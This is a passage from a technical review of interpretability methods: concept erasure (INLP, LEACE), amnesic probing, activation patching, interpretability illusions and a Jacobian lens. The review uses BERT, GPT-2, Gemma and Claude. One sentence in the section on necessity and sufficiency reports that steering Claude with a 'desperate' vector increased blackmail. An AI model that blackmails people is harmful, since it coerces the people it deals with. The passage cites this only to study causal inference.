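INLP needs repeated rounds because one classifier seldom finds every direction that predicts the property. But each round also removes any other information along the same directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that INLP generally needs 10 to 15 rounds, and that the later rounds had the same overall effect on the word vectors as projecting out random directions.

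Mean projection instead uses a single projection to remove the difference between the two class means, μ₊ − μ₋, so that both classes have the same mean. With more than two labels, the method needs a direction for each.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the procedure that makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. (The name stands for least-squares concept erasure.) Its formula is

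h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all activations. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part that varies together with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling before the result is subtracted from h. With two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ

with δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. LEACE thus measures the property along the corrected difference in means and removes it along the plain one.

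The four invented nouns from earlier show how the procedures differ. INLP's first classifier has the weights (1, −1) and its second has (1, 1). Mean projection removes the direction (2, −1). LEACE measures along (1, −1) and subtracts a multiple of (2, −1).

| Procedure | dog | dogs | tree | trees | Step from dog to tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 5) | (6, 4) | (3, 3) |
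| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 5) | (3, 3) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2.8, 5.6) | (2.8, 5.6) | (1.8, 3.6) |
| LEACE | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | (5, 4.5) | (5, 4.5) | (3, 3) |

After one round of INLP, the plurals still average half a unit higher than the singulars on each number, and a new classifier can get three of the four words right. The second round removes this remaining difference, but it also removes the difference between dogs and trees. Mean projection removes the plural information in one step but distorts the difference between the nouns, which LEACE leaves unchanged.

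### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Mean projection and LEACE rely on this theorem.

Equal averages are sufficient because researchers train probes with convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards. A probe's average loss over a class is therefore at least as high as the loss at its average score for that class. If the classes have the same average activation, a linear probe also gives them the same average score. So no linear probe can have a lower loss than one that gives this score to every example.

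For the converse, suppose the averages differ, and start with a probe whose weights are all 0. If we move the weights slightly towards μ₊ − μ₋, the logistic loss falls at a rate proportional to the distance between the averages, so some probe is better than a constant guess.

The theorem covers convex losses but not every way of using a score. If four singular words score −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four plural words all score 0, both classes average 0 and logistic regression gains nothing from the score. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 labels seven of the eight words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same warning about AUROC, which is 0.75 in this example. Few real classes are this lopsided, but outliers can have a similar effect, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge them as a weakness of mean projection.

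### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer's activations and measured how often the output layer then predicted the right word. In the main version, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

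The test has two controls. The first projects out the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations may lower accuracy. The second appends the correct labels to the erased activations as extra numbers and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring labels (%) |
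|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information at this layer left word-prediction accuracy at 94%, a gain of 0.2 points. Coarse part of speech, which has 12 categories, was also easy to decode, but removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 90%.

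Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for the task. The rank correlation over the six properties was close to zero, but with six data points it would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the correlation.

Removing part-of-speech information affected some words more than others. In a version of the experiment where BERT predicted hidden words from context, accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as *and* with *rotate* and *a* with *final*. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. We would expect such errors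 from a model that had lost part-of-speech information, and they are harder to attribute to general damage than a drop in accuracy is.

The result for dependency labels is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, and removing that many random directions also ruined the predictions.

### The experiment repeated with other erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared three erasure methods. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before erasure. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly after erasure, next to the matching random control.

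| Property removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP failed its random control for dependency labels and for fine parts of speech, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions from the classifiers. INLP needed more rounds this time than in the original experiment, and it removed 779 directions for the dependency labels. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing, so the control could hardly have scored lower. INLP's own directions overlap, so removing them left a little of the space. The comparison therefore could not have shown whether BERT uses dependency labels.

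LEACE removed only 41 directions for the dependency labels. This lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, from 94.1% to 86.8%, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4 points. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose to 96.6% after LEACE, compared with 87.1% after INLP. The LEACE score is higher than the original 94.1% because the output layer was retrained and now receives the correct label. Elazar and colleagues found that these changes raise accuracy on intact activations by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery would be about 97–98%. LEACE comes close to this, which suggests that it removed little besides the property and information correlated with it.

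The size of the drop depends heavily on the method. For coarse part of speech, it was 32 points in the original experiment and 21, 7 and 4 points with the three methods in the repetition, so we can't use it to measure how much BERT relies on part of speech. Removing any of these three properties still does more harm than removing random directions, at least with the gentler methods. That result comes from single runs on one model, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, which had shown no effect in the original experiment.

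### When erasure has no effect

Phrase boundaries are the best example in these experiments of a decodable property that a model does not use, but a null result can have several other causes.

The model may use the property only before the layer where the researcher removes it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for phrase boundaries, which they erased after the last layer, when the model had only to choose a word. Their tests with hidden words support the idea. In those tests, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at the last layer, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and had its largest effect at layer 6.

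Copies may also survive in the activations of other words, because attention spreads information between tokens. A neighbouring word's activation may indicate that a noun is plural, for example, and a removal procedure fitted to each word's own label would leave that copy in place. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

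*LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Because each erasure changes the activations in later layers, the procedure fits each layer's eraser on activations computed with the earlier erasers applied. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, scrubbing the part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure at every layer left it at 0.69. Scrubbing with INLP instead would have turned the output into gibberish.

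Even at a single layer, linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of a property. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A transformer's next block also contains an MLP, so it may be able to recover an erased property too. *LEACE* conjectures that removing nonlinear information about a property without destroying other information is intractable in general, since an activation could in principle contain the property in encrypted form.

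Erasure over a whole dataset can also leave the property readable within a part of it. Suppose men score 1 point higher than women among engineers and 1 point lower among teachers. With equal numbers in each group, men and women have the same overall average, so there is nothing to erase. A layer that accounts for profession can still read off gender. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore treats erasure within each class of the task as a separate requirement.

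### When erasure has an effect

A drop in accuracy does not prove that the model uses the removed information either. Random directions are a weak control because they match the number of directions removed but not the amount of change. In the repetition with hidden words, activations had an average cosine of 0.97 with their originals after 41 random directions were removed, and 0.89 after LEACE removed the dependency labels. Some of the extra loss of accuracy may therefore come from the larger edit. A fairer control would remove directions that account for as much of the variation but are unrelated to the labels.

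Correlated properties are the more serious problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier can rely on another property even when the intended one is sufficient for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first number of an activation represents gender and the second represents profession, with 1 for engineers and −1 for teachers. Two men have the activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two women have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number identifies gender perfectly, and each gender has one engineer and one teacher. But the gap between men and women is widest along (1, 1), where it is 2.8 units, compared with 2 along the first number alone, because profession also separates the two people closest to the boundary, a male engineer and a female teacher.

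INLP would project out the direction (1, 1) and turn the four activations into (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). A model that uses only the second number could no longer predict the profession of two of the four people. In amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the model used gender, even though it never did. Kumar and colleagues explicitly make this criticism of amnesic probing.

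Mean projection and LEACE avoid this error. The difference in means is (4, 0), so they change only the first number. But if most engineers in the data were men, the average of the second number would also differ between the genders. Complete linear erasure requires equal averages in every coordinate, so any method that achieves it has to alter the profession as well. To avoid this, researchers have to balance the data or erase gender separately within each profession.

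Part of speech is hard to erase on its own because it correlates with the word itself. A few words make up most of the determiners in any English text, so the average activation for determiners must be close to that of *the*. Erasing what distinguishes this average from those of other parts of speech therefore also erases much of what identifies *the*. This could explain why prediction accuracy fell so much more for determiners than for nouns, whose average resembles no particular noun. Elazar and colleagues infer that part of speech matters more for small, closed classes of words. Restoring the labels doesn't show which explanation is right, since a retrained output layer can learn to guess *the* whenever the label is "determiner".

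Erasure can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Scrubbing part of speech from the largest Pythia model raised its loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte. Predicting every word from its overall frequency, with no context, would give 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so part of the damage probably comes from the unfamiliar activations.

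Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure with separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully an intervention removes the target property, and a second score measures how little it disturbs another property. Suppose an intervention tries to erase whether a noun is singular or plural, but a new probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, rather than the 0.5 expected after full erasure. Completeness is then 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If a probe for the other property shifts from 0.9 to 0.7, the second score is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.53.

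One study tested six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT, including INLP but not LEACE. For all six, improving one score worsened the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, such as from singular to plural. One likely reason is that ordinary sentences contain many singular and plural nouns but none without number.

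## What interventions on a direction can and cannot show

Researchers rarely know in advance which properties a language model needs, so they cannot easily check whether a conclusion drawn from an erasure experiment is correct. Artificial languages make this easier because their rules determine what a model has to track.

### Finding the matching bracket

In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. To predict the closing bracket, a model must find that open bracket and identify its type. The depth of nesting, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after the six brackets, does not determine the type.

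In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models chose the right type 98–100% of the time for closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. Linear probes on the last block's output decoded nesting depth better than the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. Predictions of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions were worse than always guessing the average (R² = −0.17).

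Removing the depth probe's direction did not reduce accuracy on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket and 18 levels. The table shows the effect of removing the distance probe's directions from 64-dimensional activations.

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions (points) | Accuracy lost, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
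| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner had a far larger effect. It lowered scores on the harder versions by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link lowered them by 1.4 points.

This contrast does not show that the models ignore depth, because the accuracy measure covers only the type of the closing bracket. Depth would help a model predict when a string can end or when it has reached the maximum depth and must close a bracket, and the measure would not detect a drop in accuracy on those predictions.

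The removal may also have left some information about the open bracket's type in place. A probe identified the type perfectly, yet removing the probe's direction did much less harm than blocking the attention link. The probe reads the last block's output, from which the model directly computes its prediction, and a correct prediction depends on the type. If the researchers removed the direction there, enough information about the type must have remained for the output matrix to use.

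Sharma and colleagues also found that the depth and distance directions may matter earlier. They translated the probes' directions into the second layer's queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, and removed them there. Attention to the matching bracket, normally about 0.98 or more, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions thus seem to help the model find the bracket, though it no longer needs them afterwards. But the researchers report no random control for this test, and removing any 8 to 32 of the 64 dimensions could disrupt attention.

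Activation patching gave a clearer location. The researchers changed the type of an open bracket so that the model answered wrongly, then restored activations from the original run at the closing bracket. Restoring them before the second layer's attention never recovered the right answer, and restoring them afterwards always did. Only the failure is informative. As the paper acknowledges, the architecture guarantees the recovery, because no information from the altered bracket can enter after the second layer's attention.

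A version with English-like sentences tested subject–verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns were randomly singular or plural. Four models trained from different random starting points reached at least 99.2% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of them. The fourth also used the first layer, so the researchers had to block this attention in both layers.

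This experiment confirms that one attention link can be critical. The probe decoded whether the subject was singular or plural, which determines the verb's form, and the researchers describe no attempt to remove that direction. The experiment is therefore not another example of decodable information that a model does not use.

### A truth direction split into features

A probe's direction can also be a mixture of components that matter to the output and components that don't. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. They took the general truth direction defined by Bürger and colleagues, w, from layer 20 at the last token before the answer. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they rewrote each activation as an approximate sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, so that

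w · h ≈ sum over features of fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

They ranked all 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to fᵢ, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

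The researchers then subtracted selected features from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The next table compares sets of 16 features from a repeat of the experiment with five random seeds.

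| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 3 adds 0.6. The features in the first row, which a learned mask selected for their contribution to the score, had almost the same effect as the whole truth direction, whose removal flipped 18.1% of answers. So the direction influences the answer, and the experiment mainly shows that the probe's weights alone don't identify the features responsible.

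Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did 100% of the time for every set. The shared features flipped more answers than the features with the highest alignment, and the size of the edit does not explain this, because the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the features with the highest alignment.

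This check rules out gibberish, but a model that always answered "False" would also pass. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers conclude that removing the shared features takes away evidence for "True". But the model is about to write its answer at this token, so the features might instead promote the word "True" regardless of the statement. Having the model answer with different words would help distinguish these explanations.

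The difference between the sets was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. All these results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task.

### Categories that are easier to read than to change

The gap between reading and control can also vary between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues extended the linear relational embedding to hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They computed a vector for each parent category and predicted an item's parent by choosing the vector that had the largest dot product with the item's activation. To test control, they subtracted the old parent's vector and added the new parent's at every layer. The edit succeeded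 if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: read (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: changed (%) | Qwen3 14B: read (%) | Qwen3 14B: changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76 | 63 | 76 | 55 |
| Research topics | 69 | 14 | 58 | 12 |
| Persons | 92 | 69 | 85 | 25 |
| Organisations | 96 | 75 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 90 | 65 | 80 | 12 |

Across the four models, accuracy ranged from just over 50% to 98%. It fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parents among the test items, so the vectors capture specific pairings, not just the difference between items and categories. Control also depended on the direction used. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same length.

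The low success rates for Qwen3 14B are evidence that these directions control its predictions only weakly. The model may still use categories, because the vector used to read a concept can differ from the one needed to change it. Vectors from one domain often identified parents in another but rarely changed the model's predictions of them, which suggests that decoding can work with a less accurate direction than steering requires.

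A further test changed only the direct parent and measured the effect on higher categories. For instance, editing the activation for Tiberias, a city in Israel, towards "Morocco" made Llama 3.1 8B prefer Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. This is better evidence than a changed country name, because the edit didn't specify the continent. However, in edits that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30% of cases and the continent in 63%. In many cases, therefore, the continent changed when the country didn't, so the model can't have inferred the new continent from a new country. The edit may have shifted several geographical properties at once.

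### A patch through a dormant pathway

A successful edit can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results to get the output. For example, the input 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1) and the output 1.

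The first number is disconnected from the output because nothing uses it. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. To patch along a direction, we replace only the part of the activation that lies along it.

| Patch | Hidden numbers | Output |
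|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 1) | (3.67, 2.67, 3.67) | 9 |

Patching the disconnected or the dormant number alone does not change the output. But patching along their sum, (1, 1, 0), gives the same output as patching the number that normally determines it. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Variation in the disconnected number therefore causes the patch to set the dormant number to 2, a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

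Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The test sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone, so the next word should be *Mary*. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that block with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched. They patched this direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name.

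| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under a comparable test, and the researchers regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

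Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in the weights. Editing a fact can therefore work by the same mechanism: the edit makes the model give a new answer by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one. This may explain why edits succeed in layers where other methods find no evidence that the fact is stored.

### The reply

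Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third number of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the input. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part that does not affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

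That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching along a vector of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to length 1, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the objection still applies, though for a different reason.

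Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so the effect reflects geometry and is not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the three roles in the tiny network depend on treating its hidden numbers as separate parts. If we rotate the hidden layer, the misleading direction can take the place of the faithful one. They think this defence is weaker for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

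In their reply, Wu and colleagues are less convinced by the evidence from GPT-2, where they interpret 4.2% changed answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by half can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

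Much of this dispute is about the word "illusion". The reply is right that finding such a pathway, if one exists, reveals something the network can do, but it does not show that the network ordinarily computes its answers that way.

### When a part does more than the whole

Patching along (1, 1, 1) in the tiny network gives an output of 9, while replacing the whole activation gives 5. The patch leaves out the rest of the activation difference, which would have lowered the output by 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that in any network, to a first approximation, one part of the difference can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have the opposite effect. The reason is that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole.

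Training can select a direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran distributed alignment search (DAS) in 14 models on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows, the learned direction typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole activation, depending on the model. With a loss that targeted the whole activation's effect, the direction's effect was within 3% of that target in the median case. The excess therefore came mostly from the training objective.

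In six smaller models, patching the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one example, the input to a small Qwen model was a positive or negative film review. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the review, whereas patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. Almost all of this difference disappeared when the researchers held attention patterns fixed, so the direction worked mainly by drawing attention to the verb.

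Directions trained to change the output are more affected by this problem than the simpler directions used in most probing studies. In the six models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, patching the difference-in-means direction had about 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation. They tested only patching, and they caution that their figures don't carry over to steering or erasure.

One recommended check is to report the effect of patching the whole activation beside that of any learned direction. If patching the whole activation at a location has no effect, a learned direction's success there is not evidence that the network uses that location. This comparison misses some misleading directions, such as (1, 1, 0), because patching along it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. A larger effect than the whole activation's does not prove that a direction is illusory.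 In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole activation.

### Necessary, sufficient and ordinarily used

Erasure tests whether a direction is necessary, meaning that the output gets worse when the direction is removed. Patching and steering test whether changing the activation along a direction is sufficient to change the output. A model ordinarily uses a direction if, on normal inputs, differences along it cause differences in the output. Researchers often infer ordinary use from evidence of either necessity or sufficiency.

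A model can use a pathway that is not necessary. In the fourth agreement model, blocking the second layer's link to the subject was not enough because the first layer also supplied information. An intervention can also change a behaviour that normally has another cause. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude blackmail more often, but this alone does not show that desperation caused the blackmail in unsteered runs.

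A direction can pass both tests and still not be the one the network normally uses. In the tiny network, patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the output as intended. Projecting this direction out changes the hidden numbers to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0 for every input. These results make the direction seem sufficient and necessary, but both interventions work by giving the dormant number a value it never has otherwise.

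A better test of whether the model ordinarily uses a direction keeps other pathways at their normal values during the intervention. If we patch along (1, 1, 0) but hold the second number at 0, the output stays at 1. Patching the third number still changes the output to 5. Freezing attention patterns applies the same idea to a transformer, although it also blocks any legitimate effect that passes through attention. Researchers therefore need some idea of which pathways the model normally uses before choosing what to hold fixed.

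### Directions defined by their effect on output

Instead of finding a direction with labels and then testing its influence, researchers can start from influence. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which does this for every token in the vocabulary. For each layer it computes

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is an activation at that layer and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same or a later token. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. If u is the output vector of the word *spider*, the direction for *spider* is uᵀJ. An activation with a high score along it would, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to write *spider* now or later.

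The linear relational embedding uses the same derivatives for one relation at a time, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over all kinds of text. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as if J were the identity. It agrees with the Jacobian lens in the last layers but is less reliable in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a map trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

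The tiny network shows how this differs from a labelled probe. A probe fitted with a small penalty to predict x from (x, 0, x) has weights close to (0.5, 0, 0.5). Half its weight goes to the disconnected first number, because a probe finds what varies even if it has no effect on the output. The derivative of the output is (0, 2, 1), which ignores the disconnected number but gives the dormant second number the largest weight, because a derivative finds what could influence the output even if it never varies. The features with the highest gradients in Gemma illustrate this weakness of derivatives, since they flipped only 5.4% of answers.

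Anthropic's researchers tested the lens on concepts that the model needs to answer a prompt but does not write. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed *spider* in Claude's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the *spider* and *ant* directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

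The *spider* direction might contain some of the direction for *8*. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They also compared the lens with labelled directions. For 90 prompts, they computed a difference in means for the unspoken concept and split it into a part made of 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when they held the lens part at its normal values. The remainder, which accounted for most of the variance, thus influenced the answer mainly through the lens part.

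Whether the model uses a direction can also depend on the task. The *Spanish* direction was active in four tasks in which Claude was given a Spanish passage. Swapping it for *French* changed the answer when the researchers asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it (from García Márquez to Victor Hugo). The swap had no effect when the model continued the passage in Spanish or checked whether the text switched language. Continuing the text requires information about its language, so the model must have another representation of it. If the researchers had tested only continuation, they might have concluded that the model never uses the direction.

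The lens has limitations that labelled probes don't share. Its directions correspond to single tokens, so it can miss concepts that need several words or have no name. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The strongest lens directions together explain at most 10% of the variance in activations, and the researchers found that much grammatical information lies outside them. A probe would be better for detecting that information.

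The lens also selects directions for their average effect on output, so some of its success is to be expected. The swaps between intermediate concepts are more informative because they change a word that the model never writes, but they often fail. In a test where one swap had to change the answers to many different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly active, particularly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them.
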